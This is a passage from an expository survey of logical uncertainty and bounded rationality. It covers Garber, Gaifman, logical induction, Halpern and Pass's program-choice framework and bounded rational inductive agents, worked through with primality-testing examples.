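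To make room for such a credence, Garber suggests thinking of probability theory as a pocket calculator rather than a scientific robot. The robot would need a language for everything in science and mathematics. The user of a calculator enters only the statements that matter to the problem, and "*h* entails *e*" can be entered as a basic statement with no internal structure. The possible cases are then all the ways of marking the basic statements true or false. In some of them "*h* entails *e*" is false, even if *h* really does entail *e*, so a credence of 0.4 in it does not lead to a loss in every case. Tautologies built from the basic statements, such as "*h* or not *h*", must still get 1.

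Garber requires zero credence in any case where *h* and "*h* entails *e*" are both true and *e* is false, so that the new statements behave like entailments. He proves that even with this rule, some coherent set of credences gives every entailment statement a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where *h* is a tautology and *e* a contradiction. He also gives a numerical example in which *e* is old evidence with a credence of 1.

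| | *h* is true | *h* is false |
|---|---|---|
| *h* entails *e* | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* does not entail *e* | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent starts with a credence of 0.4 in *h*. If it discovers the entailment, its credence rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and if it discovers that there is none, its credence falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

These numbers are enough to calculate the value of a computation. Suppose the agent has to say whether *h* is true, with the payoffs of the running example. Without further thought, its best answer is "false", with an expected utility of 2. If it first works out whether *h* entails *e*, it has a 40% chance of ending with a credence of 0.75 in *h*, where answering "true" has an expected utility of 5, and a 60% chance of ending with 0.17, where answering "false" has an expected utility of 6.67. The average is 6, so the derivation raises expected utility by 4, not counting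 the resources it uses. The forecast of the result and the credence after it come from the same table, which meets the second requirement.

However, the agent chooses the numbers in the table. It could keep its credences of 0.4 in *h* and 0.4 in the entailment and change the top left entry to 0.17, adjusting the others to match. The derivation would then be worth nothing, because "false" would be the best answer whatever the agent found. With 0.4 in that entry, the derivation would settle whether *h* is true and be worth 8. All three tables satisfy Garber's rules.

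### A limited stock of sentences

Garber's model leaves out all the logical structure within its basic statements. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) includes as much of that structure as the agent has the resources to handle. The agent assigns credences to a limited set of sentences, and a logical relation constrains those credences only if the agent can prove it using only sentences in the set.

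Suppose the stock contains "83 × 97 = 8,051", "8,051 is composite" and the statement that the first implies the second. If the agent gives the implication a credence of 1, its credence that 8,051 is composite must be at least as high as its credence in the multiplication. If it gives the multiplication 0.2, it may give "8,051 is composite" 0.2 or 0.9 but not 0.1. Nothing in the stock corrects the 0.2. If the agent adds the intermediate steps of the multiplication and gives them a credence of 1 too, both credences must go to 1. Thinking longer means adding statements to the stock, and each addition may rule out credences that were acceptable before.

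The proposals of Hacking, Garber and Gaifman all regulate how an agent's credences fit together, but do little to constrain their values. An agent could satisfy all three and still assign 99% probability to each of a thousand numbers near 2^40 being prime, although only about 36 in a typical thousand of that size are. One can criticise such an agent for its record over many similar questions, and logical induction turns this kind of criticism into a formal standard.

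### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction treats credences as prices. On each day *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, a market lists a price P*ₙ*(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A price of 0.75 on day *n* represents a credence of 0.75 that day.

A deductive process runs alongside the market and produces a growing list of proved sentences. *D*ₙ is the finite list on day *n*, and each day's list includes the previous day's. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, *D*ₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The aim is to have good prices for sentences well before they appear on the list.

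A trader is a rule that sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day, given the prices up to and including that day. Buying 3 shares at 0.40 and selling 2 at 0.30 costs 0.60. A trader is efficient if it can compute its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*, which allows it more time each day. Each efficient trader represents a pattern that someone with that much time could notice. For example, one might buy shares of "*k* is composite" for every even number *k* on the market.

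The number of shares a trader orders must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no stable prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought at any price below 0.5 and sold at any other would then trade at every price. If its orders instead changed continuously from buying to selling, it would do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences approach 0.5, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

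### The criterion of exploitation

Judging whether a trader beats the market requires a way to value shares in sentences not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds that assign "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in *D*ₙ true. Arithmetic may fail in a plausible world, so many of these worlds are impossible, and the growing list of theorems gradually rules them out.

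In a given world, a trader's net holdings are worth the number of shares it owns in true sentences, minus the shares it has sold in true sentences, plus or minus the cash it has received or spent. Now collect the values of its holdings after every day *n*, in every world plausible on that day:

{ W(*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day *n* }

Here *T*ᵢ is the trade on day *i*, and W(…) is the value of the total in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's apparent losses are limited but its apparent gains could grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

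Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader's worst position is on day 19, when it has spent 9.50 and its shares are still worthless in some plausible world. From day 20 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is 500 ahead, and it gains another 0.50 every day.

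A trader can also profit from sentences that never appear on the list. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30 spends 5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the twenty shares are together worth at least 10. If the prices stay the same and the trader repeats the purchase daily, its gains grow without limit.

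This makes precise Hacking's idea that only some losses should count. A bookmaker who happens to know the factors of one number can win a bet against a logical inductor, but can't keep winning without limit with any polynomial-time method.

### How the algorithm finds prices

For any deductive process, an algorithm can compute prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Suppose, for example, that there are only two traders and one sentence. At a price of *p*, the optimistic trader buys 0.9 − *p* shares and the pessimistic trader buys 3 × (0.5 − *p*), where a negative number means selling. Together they order 2.4 − 4*p* shares, which is 0 when *p* is 0.6. At that price the optimist buys 0.3 shares and the pessimist sells 0.3, so the market takes no position and can't lose money to the two traders combined.

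With many sentences, the algorithm has to find all the prices at once, because an order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Continuity guarantees that suitable prices exist, by the same kind of fixed-point theorem economists use to prove that markets can clear. The algorithm searches through lists of prices until it finds one where the traders' combined order can gain almost nothing in any world. The permitted gain is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.

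There are infinitely many efficient traders, so the algorithm enumerates them and adds more of them each day to a single "supertrader". It scales down their orders so that none can lose more than a fixed budget, and gives later traders so little weight that the total possible loss across all traders is finite. If any trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually outweigh the others' losses, and the supertrader's gains would grow without limit. But those gains can't exceed 1, so no trader exploits the market. The market also learns through these budgets, because a trader that keeps losing runs out of money and stops affecting the prices.

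### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the properties they derive by showing that some efficient trader could exploit the market if the prices lacked the property.

The simplest result is that every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, for example, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 0.2 on each swing. The limits obey all the laws of probability, with 1 for theorems, 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and values strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences they leave undecided. Waiting for proofs is enough to get the limits right for theorems and refutable sentences, so the results about prices before a proof arrives matter more to a planner.

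A program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, with a running time that grows rapidly with the input and no general proof that it never outputs anything else. The sentence "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it requires running the program. A logical inductor's credence in the *n*th such sentence on day *n* still approaches 1, however much later the proof appears. If the credence fell below, say, 0.95 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and collect the profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the rigorous mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after enough earlier ones had turned out to be correct.

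The credences in the three separate outputs also come to add up to 1, even while there is no way to tell which is right. More generally, a logical inductor learns any linear relation between the truth values of sentences that an efficient program can list. In the long run, this rules out the mistake of the agent with credences of 0.08 and 0.9. "*n* is composite" and "the test returns 'composite'" always have the same truth value, so the difference between their prices must approach 0 over a list of such pairs.

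When there is no better pattern to find, the credences approach frequencies. Consider a sequence of statements, each of the form "this decimal digit of pi is a 7". An efficient trader can compute the *n*th digit of pi by day *n*, so Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much farther out, at positions given by the very fast-growing Ackermann function. Suppose that about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient way of selecting statements, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out true ones more or less often than that. Then the credence on day *n* that the *n*th of these digits is a 7 approaches 0.1 as *n* grows. The credence for each digit stays near 0.1 until there are resources to compute the digit, and eventually goes to 0 or 1. The assumption about pi is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

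The condition on selection forces the market's prices to reflect every clue that is quick to compute. Suppose the price of "composite" is 0.964 for every number on a long list drawn from around 2^40. This matches the overall frequency, but a trader can buy "composite" for the even numbers and make a guaranteed 0.036 on each. It can also sell "composite" for the odd numbers, of which only about 92.8% are composite, and make 0.036 on average. These gains stop only when the price is 1 for the even numbers and about 0.928 for the odd ones.

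Good credences can still have a poor track record for a while. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is assigned a different remote digit of pi. All the statements in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. An agent that has not computed the digits should give each statement a credence of 0.5. But if the block of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 statements are true, and if the next block turns out false, most of the statements so far are false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error on a sequence of decidable statements keeps returning towards 0, but it need not stay close to 0. An agent whose questions all depend on the same computation, which it has not run, could do badly for a long time.

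Some of the results concern running time. If an efficient program lists other programs that all eventually halt, the credence on day *n* that the *n*th one halts approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if that program will run for far longer than *n* days. If none of them halts, the credence on day *n* that the *n*th will halt within *f*(*n*) steps approaches 0, for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows. A planner could therefore use a logical inductor to get the credences that the third requirement calls for, in statements such as "this test will finish within a million steps".

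Finally, a logical inductor comes to trust its later credences. Let *X* be a computable quantity between 0 and 1. For a suitable list of such quantities, the inductor's expectation of *X* today approaches the value it expects today to assign to *X* on a given later day. If its credence that *n* is composite is 0.964, the agent may foresee that a test will raise this credence to 1 or lower it to 0, but its forecasts must average 0.964. A stronger result is that today's credence in a statement, conditional on the later credence being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9.

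The calculations in the running example rely on this kind of trust, because they assume that the agent will be right to act on whatever credence it has after the test. For the deal over *n*, the same trust is unhelpful, and some have argued that an agent with such trust would always favour thinking longer before committing.

### From a frequency to the worth of a test

An agent can often get a usable credence from a known frequency, without a market. By the prime number theorem, the proportion of primes among whole numbers near *N* is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of *N*. The natural logarithm of 2^40, a little over a trillion, is about 27.7, so about 3.6% of the numbers near it are prime.

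If the agent knows only that *n* is near 2^40, a reasonable credence that it is composite is therefore 0.964. Answering "composite" has an expected utility of 20 × 0.964 − 10, or about 9.28. Ignoring the utility lost by running it, a perfect test adds about 0.72, because there is a 3.6% chance that *n* is prime, and in that case the agent gains 10 instead of losing 10. If running the test lowers utility by 1, the agent should just answer "composite".

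Facts about *n* that take little computation to check can change the probability that it is prime. Ruling out a prime factor *p* multiplies the proportion of primes among the remaining candidates by *p*/(*p* − 1), so ruling out 2 doubles it and ruling out 3 then multiplies it by 1.5.

| What the agent knows about *n* | Credence that *n* is prime | Expected utility of answering "composite" | Worth of a perfect test before cost |
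|---|---|---|---|
| near 2^40 | 0.036 | 9.28 | 0.72 |
| also odd | 0.072 | 8.56 | 1.44 |
| also not divisible by 3 | 0.108 | 7.84 | 2.16 |
| also not divisible by 5 | 0.135 | 7.29 | 2.71 |
| also not divisible by 7 | 0.158 | 6.84 | 3.16 |
| no prime factor below 100 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Each failed division makes the full test more valuable, because it makes the agent less sure of its best answer. An agent that must give up 3 to run the test should skip it in the first four rows and run it in the last two.

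The agent can also use the table to plan ahead. Suppose running the test reduces its payoff by 1 and checking the last digit reduces it by practically nothing. Answering "composite" immediately is worth 9.28, and running the test immediately is worth 9. If the agent checks the last digit first, it has a 50% chance of finding that *n* is even and gaining 10, and a 50% chance of finding that *n* is odd, in which case it should run the test and gain 9. This plan is worth 9.5 on average, so it beats answering immediately, even though running the test first does not.

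These credences satisfy the first two requirements, and an agent that knows the prime number theorem can get them with a few multiplications. But they depend on treating *n* as a typical number of its size, so the agent has to decide which other numbers *n* resembles. If *n* comes from someone who chooses numbers for cryptography, it may well be a product of two large primes, and having no small factors is little evidence that it is prime. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and discusses the implications for "semi-rigorous proofs", Doron Zeilberger's term for arguments that make a theorem nearly certain without proving it. MacFie concludes that such proofs would contain an inherent element of subjectivity.

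Logical induction replaces this judgement with competition between traders, but doesn't produce the 0.964. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002 that an algorithm can decide whether a number is prime in time polynomial in its number of digits. An efficient trader can therefore run this test on any list of numbers that an efficient program can write out. As *n* grows, the market's day-*n* credence that the *n*th number on the list is composite approaches 0 or 1 instead of settling at a frequency. A logical inductor's prices thus already reflect the result of the test that the agent was deciding whether to run.

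Garrabrant and colleagues note that one could define efficiency more strictly, for example by giving traders time proportional to *n*², and get a weaker inductor that runs faster. In principle, one could give traders too little time to test primality but enough to detect even numbers and multiples of 3. The agent would then have to know how much computation its question takes before choosing an inductor.

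### Guarantees without a deadline

The results about logical inductors describe what their credences approach over time, but an agent has to act on a particular day. When Garrabrant and colleagues write that a logical inductor learns something "in a timely manner", they mean that for any margin of error there is some day *N* after which the *n*th credence is within that margin on day *n*. They set no limit on how late day *N* may be.

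"Logical Induction" proves that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. The criterion therefore guarantees little about the credences on any given day. One could replace every credence in a logical inductor's first million days with 0.99, including the credences in contradictions, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. A trader could make a lot of money in that time, but only a finite amount, which the criterion allows. An agent that has to answer one question about *n* and then stop may consult the market during those million days and get one of these arbitrary credences.

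URMAX had the same difficulty with its long-run average, but the problem is worse here. URMAX at least has a threshold for when an agent should stop exploring, while a logical inductor gives an agent no comparable sign that its credences have become reliable. The specific algorithm does better than the criterion requires, because it is not designed to output nonsense at any stage, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that its convergence bounds are poor.

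### The cost of consulting a logical inductor

The algorithm also fails the fourth requirement, that consulting a representation should take less work than doing the computation it is about. Testing whether a number near 2^40 is prime by trial division takes at most about 82,000 divisions, one for each prime up to 2^20. If a market had to price just ten sentences in whole hundredths, there would be 101 possible prices for each sentence and about 10^20 possible lists of prices. The algorithm might have to go through many of these lists, checking what the traders could gain in different worlds. A cleverer search might do much better, but the published algorithm establishes only that suitable prices can be computed, however long that takes.

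Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from reasoning about logical facts. Their algorithm has the first 12, although they designed it for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation. The other ten follow, which is good evidence that the criterion captures something general about sound reasoning. No method could have all 17. For instance, a computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit cannot also become certain of every true statement of the form "every number has this property" as it checks more cases.

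The algorithm does not run efficiently or direct its effort towards the statements that bear on a decision, and these are the two properties a planner needs most. It assigns probabilities to every sentence in the language and does no extra work on *n* when the right answer is worth 10. The agent can get from it a credence that *n* is composite and forecasts for several tests, but it still has to decide which test to run.

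Work since 2016 has mostly built on the criterion rather than reduced the computation needed to satisfy it. The theory of bounded rational inductive agents, for example, applies a similar test to an agent's choices instead of its credences. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to how an agent should assign probabilities before it has a proof. The agent in its example is still searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and revises its confidence as new theorems are proved. *Math for AI safety* uses the 2016 definition, with polynomial-time traders, bounded risk and no deadline by which the probabilities have to be good.

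## Choosing a program whose output and running time are uncertain

A logical inductor can supply credences about several tests, but the agent must still choose which test to run, if any. In 2010 Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed treating this choice as an ordinary decision among programs. The agent facing *n* chooses a program that takes *n* as input and returns "prime", "composite" or "pass". Its utility depends on both the answer and the resources the program uses. Answering without thinking counts as running a very short program.

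### Computational decision problems

The idea comes from game theory. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, trace it to a 1986 model by Ariel Rubinstein in which players choose simple machines to play for them, and a larger machine lowers its player's utility. Halpern and Pass allow any program and let the reduction depend on the input, because a program may run much longer on some inputs than on others.

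For a single agent, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, define a computational decision problem by eight components.

| Component | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | states | whether *n* is prime, what each program would return and how long it would run |
| *T* | inputs | the numbers the agent may have to classify |
| *A* | actions | "prime", "composite", pass |
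| Pr | the agent's probabilities for pairs of a state and an input | a credence of 0.5 that *n* is composite |
| 𝓜 | available programs | "answer 'composite'", "run the test and report the result" |
| *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*) | output of program *M* on input *t* in state *s* | the answer |
| *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*) | complexity of running *M* on *t* in state *s* | the number of steps |
| *u*(*s*, *t*, *a*, *c*) | utility of action *a* at complexity *c* | 10 for a right answer, less the loss from running the program |

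The expected utility of choosing *M* is the sum, over every pair of a state and an input, of

Pr(*s*, *t*) × *u*(*s*, *t*, *O*(*M*, *s*, *t*), *C*(*M*, *s*, *t*))

and the agent should choose the program for which this sum is largest.

Complexity can stand for a program's running time, memory use or length, or for the difficulty of thinking of the program. In Halpern and colleagues' primality example, complexity is 0 if the program finishes within 2^20 steps and 10 otherwise, which amounts to a deadline. If reading each piece of evidence also takes effort, the best program reads a certain number of pieces and ignores the rest. Halpern and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why people give first impressions so much weight.

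*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) instead penalizes running time by shrinking the payoff by a fixed proportion for each step. This is simpler, but it suits gains better than losses. A payoff of −10 would also move toward zero, so a slow mistake would count as less harmful than a quick one.

As an example of the formula, suppose the agent will receive a number drawn at random from the 119 whole numbers from 170 to 288, and each division lowers its utility by 1. The programs below differ in how many primes they use for trial division.

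| Primes tried | Answer if none divides | Average payoff | Average number of divisions | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | "composite" | 6.30 | 0 | 6.30 |
| 2, 3 | "prime" | 7.14 | 1.50 | 5.65 |
| 2, 3, 5 | "prime" | 8.49 | 1.82 | 6.66 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | "prime" | 9.16 | 2.08 | 7.08 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | "prime" | 9.66 | 2.31 | 7.35 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | "prime" | 10 | 2.51 | 7.49 |

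The agent should choose the full test. If it considered only programs that make at most two divisions, it would answer "composite" immediately, so the choice of 𝓜 matters. If each division lowered its utility by 1.5, answering immediately would be best even with all six programs available.

### States that misdescribe a program

A program that uses no random numbers has exactly one output and one running time on a given input. But *O* and *C* also depend on the state, because the agent may not know what the program will do. If its credence that *M* will meet the deadline is 2/3, the states where *M* meets the deadline have a total probability of 2/3. If *M* in fact takes longer, all of those states contradict mathematics, as do states where a composite number is prime. Halpern and colleagues accept this and call these states impossible worlds, in the philosophers' sense.

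A single distribution covers facts, outputs and running times, so it can represent what can be learned from a program's running time. Suppose the agent's credence that *n* is composite is 0.5, and it thinks a search for factors has an 80% chance of finding one within 1,000 steps if *n* is composite. If the search finds no factor in 1,000 steps, the credence in "composite" should fall to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A program that searches for 1,000 steps and then answers "prime" if it has found nothing has an expected payoff of 8, compared with 1 for passing. If the agent has the probabilities, the distribution therefore meets the second and third requirements, which are to forecast results and to represent computing time.

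### The value of computational information

Information can be valuable because it makes a computation easier, even if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the answer. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a secret number between 1 and 1,000 locked in a safe. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, and learning the secret is worth 1,000,000. After the agent learns the first 20 digits, each possible secret still has a probability of 0.001, so those digits have no value in a standard calculation based only on beliefs about the secret.

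The calculation changes once the agent is choosing among programs. Suppose it learns which member *q* of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true, and then chooses a program. The value of this computational information is

Σ Pr(*q*) × sup EU(*M* | *q*) − sup EU(*M*)

where the sum runs over the possibilities, EU(*M* | *q*) is the expected utility of *M* after the agent has learned *q*, and "sup" means the highest value that programs in 𝓜 reach or approach. Halpern and Pass use "sup" because an infinite set of programs may have no best member.

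Suppose the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations. Without a hint, its chance of opening the safe is 2^20/2^40, or about one in a million, so its expected utility is about 0.95. If it knows 20 digits, only 2^20 combinations remain. It can try them all, so its expected utility is 1,000,000.

| Digits known | Combinations left | Chance of opening the safe | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^40 | 2^−20 | 0.95 |
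| 10 | 2^30 | 2^−10 | 977 |
| 19 | 2^21 | 1/2 | 500,000 |
| 20 | 2^20 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 21 | 2^19 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The first digit adds 0.95, the twentieth adds 500,000 and the twenty-first adds nothing. Doubling the number of combinations the computer can try in the same time is worth as much as one more digit.

The safe's combination is a fact about the world, so this example does not need impossible states. It would need them if the combination were the smaller prime factor of a number printed on the door. A logically omniscient agent would then open the safe immediately and have no use for a hint.

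In the primality example, the agent can ask what it would be worth to be told a good algorithm. Suppose it is certain that some program always answers correctly before the deadline, but doesn't know which one. Once told, it can expect the full 10. How much it gains depends on where the number comes from:

- If all numbers below 2^40 are equally likely, about 3.7% of them are prime. Always answering "composite" is already worth about 9.25, so being told the algorithm adds at most 0.75.
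- If someone chooses the number so that "prime" and "composite" are equally likely, and quick tests reveal almost nothing, the best the agent can do is pass for 1. Being told the algorithm is then worth close to 9.

The second figure depends on the composite numbers being hard to recognise, as products of two large primes are. If they were typical composite numbers of their size, about half would be even. The agent could then answer "composite" for even numbers and "prime" for odd ones, with an expected utility of about 5.2. The algorithm would then be worth at most 4.8.

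Learning whether one particular program is good is usually worth much less. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that *n* is composite, it loses nothing by running the program, and a bad program would be right half the time.

| Credence that the program is good | Best choice without further information | Value of learning whether it is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | pass | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | pass or run it | 0.9 |
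| 0.5 | run it | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | run it | 0.1 |

If the program is probably bad, the agent expects only to confirm that it should not run it. If the program is probably good, the agent would run it anyway.

An agent can use the same approach to value a conversation in which its questions depend on earlier answers. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 has a utility of 100. A blind guess has an expected utility of 1, but seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the number, so the conversation is worth 99. Suppose instead that the informant sends the product of two large primes and will reveal the number only to someone who factors it. The offer is still worth 99 to an agent that loses no utility by factoring, but it is worth nothing to one that would lose more than 99.

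### Choosing before or after the input is known

For any particular number, either the program that always outputs "prime" or the one that always outputs "composite" is correct, and both are very fast because they do no arithmetic. It therefore matters whether the agent chooses its program before or after it learns the input.

Halpern and Pass give an example where an agent must say whether a random odd number of about 100 binary digits is prime, or pass. A right answer gives a utility of 2, a wrong answer −1,000, and passing 1. Giving a fixed answer has no time penalty, while running any primality test lowers utility by 2.

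An agent that chooses before seeing the number should pass. Testing the number and answering correctly is worth 0, and always answering "composite" is worth about −27, because nearly 3% of such numbers are prime. But for any given number, the program that states the right answer without testing is worth 2. In standard game theory, a strategy that is best before a player learns its private information is also best for each piece of information it might learn, but this no longer holds when computation reduces the player's payoff.

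If arithmetic holds in every state, an agent that chooses a program after seeing the number is logically omniscient again, because the program with the right answer has the highest expected utility. One remedy is for the agent to choose before seeing the number. In the example, the input can be any of the 119 numbers from 170 to 288, of which 97 are composite and 22 are prime, so "answer 'composite'" has an expected utility of 6.30 without any impossible states. If the agent instead chooses after reading that its number is 221, the same program has an expected utility of 10. Lowering that to 6.30 requires impossible states where 221 is prime, with a total weight of 22/119.

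A planner usually knows the question before it decides how to answer it. It can pretend that it does not yet know *n*, but it then has to decide which other numbers it might have received, which is the same judgement it needed to get a credence from the prime number theorem. An agent that will face many numbers has a better reason to choose a program before seeing them, because the program has to work for all of them.

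The formula for the value of computational information falls between the two, since the agent chooses its program after learning *q* but before seeing the input. One could instead require a single program that takes *q* as part of its input. That program would have to read the hint and work out how to use it, and the value would account for the resources this uses. The difference is slight when the hint is the digits of the combination, but greater when it is an entire algorithm that the program must be able to run.

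The framework covers only one decision at a time. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) extends program choice to games with several moves. What a player knows at each move then depends on the internal state of the program it chose, so a player choosing a program also chooses what it will remember.

### Where the probabilities come from

The framework assumes that the agent already has probabilities for statements such as "*M* will halt within 10,000 steps" and "*M* gives the right answer for 221". Calculating these probabilities also takes computation. The programs could work out probabilities as well as actions, but the agent would still need some probabilities to choose among those programs.

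The rules place few limits on these probabilities, though they do prevent some errors. For example, an agent that gives 0.5 to "*n* is composite" and 0.95 to "*M* returns 'composite'" can't also be 90% sure that *M* is right, because the two statements can agree with probability at most 0.55. But two programs that differ only by one idle step can have different outputs in some states, so an agent may be confident in one and distrust the other.

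The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?* (2017) that this gap is central. He considers an agent that can go left, go right, or first calculate which has the higher expected utility. The result of the calculation depends only on the agent's credences and utilities, so he treats it as independent of how the world is. The expected utility of calculating is then an average of the values of going left and going right, minus the utility lost by calculating. If going left is worth 4 and going right 6, and the calculation is equally likely to recommend either, calculating is worth 5 minus that loss. At least one of the direct options is always better, so the agent should never calculate.

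The argument does not apply to testing *n*, because the test's result depends on whether *n* is prime. It also fails for an agent that doesn't know what its own credences imply, since such an agent treats "the calculation recommends going right" as evidence that going right is better. Schwarz similarly argues that a coherent agent that knows its credences and utilities already knows the result. Anyone with a reason to calculate must therefore be incoherent, and it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is still the right standard for such an agent. In a comment below the essay, he grants that Halpern's models can make calculating rational, but they rely on credences over impossible worlds, which he thinks need more examination.

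### The free search for the best program

Even if the agent has all the necessary probabilities, it has to find the program with the highest expected utility. Halpern and Pass explicitly leave the computation needed for this search out of the players' utilities. They consider their model appropriate for players who know, from experience or theory, how every program behaves on the relevant inputs.

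They do allow complexity to include a penalty for replacing a program the agent already has. Suppose someone recommends a program worth 7.35, a better one is worth 7.49, and switching lowers utility by 0.2. The agent should keep the first. This describes people who stick with a method they know to be slightly inferior. But to apply the rule, the agent must already know that the alternative is worth 7.49, and the penalty does not account for the work of finding that out. Adding a penalty for the comparison leads to a regress, since the agent would also have to choose how to compare.

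The earlier table of six programs shows how large the omitted computation can be. Filling it in by trial division takes 299 divisions, whereas the longest program makes only six. The full test yields about 1.18 more utility per number than answering immediately. If each division reduces utility by 1, an agent would need to classify about 250 numbers to make up for the divisions used to build the table, so an agent with only one number to classify would do better to guess.

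In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian have a designer choose the agent's program. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program that its hardware can run. They doubt that an agent could justify a less than optimal computation for a single decision, because identifying the best computation may be harder than making the decision. A designer's search can be worthwhile because the agent will use the resulting program for everything it does. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and use automated mail sorting as an example. This approach works when the designer knows which tasks the agent will face and has the resources to search, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose its own program.

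### Judging hypotheses by their record

An agent that faces many decisions can instead learn from experience which programs to trust. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of such agents, which partly answers the objection that beliefs about programs are simply assumed.

In each round *t*, a bounded rational inductive agent faces a finite set of options. It chooses one and estimates its reward, then receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and outputs a number, called its promise, for the reward. The theory applies to any chosen class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time limit. It defines a rational agent by two conditions:

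- No overestimation. Subtract each reward from the agent's estimate for that round. For every ε > 0, the average of these differences must eventually stay below ε.
- Coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. Over these tests, the total of the rewards minus the promises must fall without limit, as measured at the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

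An agent can therefore keep ignoring a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate only if it has evidence that following the hypothesis yields less than promised. Both conditions are needed, because an agent that always estimated 1 would never face a higher promise, and one that always estimated 0 would never overestimate.

Comparing rewards with promises also protects against unfair tests. Suppose each round offers several numbers and the agent receives the one it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number, and another recommends the smallest number above 1/2 when there is one. If the agent happens to test the first only in rounds where every number is small, the second will have the higher average reward even though it is worse. But the first can promise the largest number each time, so its reward will always match its promise.

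Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. For example, a hypothesis that keeps promising 0.9 for an option whose reward averages 0.5 loses about 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon can't bid 0.9.

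Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, such as 1/(*t* × *i*²) for the *i*-th hypothesis in round *t*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always recover and be tested again. The combined allowance of all hypotheses in a round shrinks towards 0 over time, which keeps the agent's average overestimation from staying above 0.

### Bets on digits of pi and tests for primes

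Suppose that in round *t* the agent can take a known amount *x*ₜ or a bet that pays the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. If nobody with the agent's resources can predict these digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the bet when *x*ₜ is below 1/2 and the known amount when it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the two conditions lead to this behaviour:

1. One hypothesis always recommends *x*ₜ and promises *x*ₜ. It never breaks a promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least *x*ₜ.
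2. Another always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. Since the agent's choice of when to test it can't be correlated with the digits, the tests pay 1/2 on average and the record of the hypothesis keeps improving. The agent's estimate must therefore also reach at least that promise. This holds for promises as close to 1/2 as one likes.
3. In the long run, the estimate is at least the larger of 1/2 and *x*ₜ. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much on average. It can do so only by choosing the better option in almost all rounds.

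The agent never has to compute the digits or be given a credence of 1/2. A more general theorem covers any option whose rewards vary unpredictably, in this sense, around an easily computed average.

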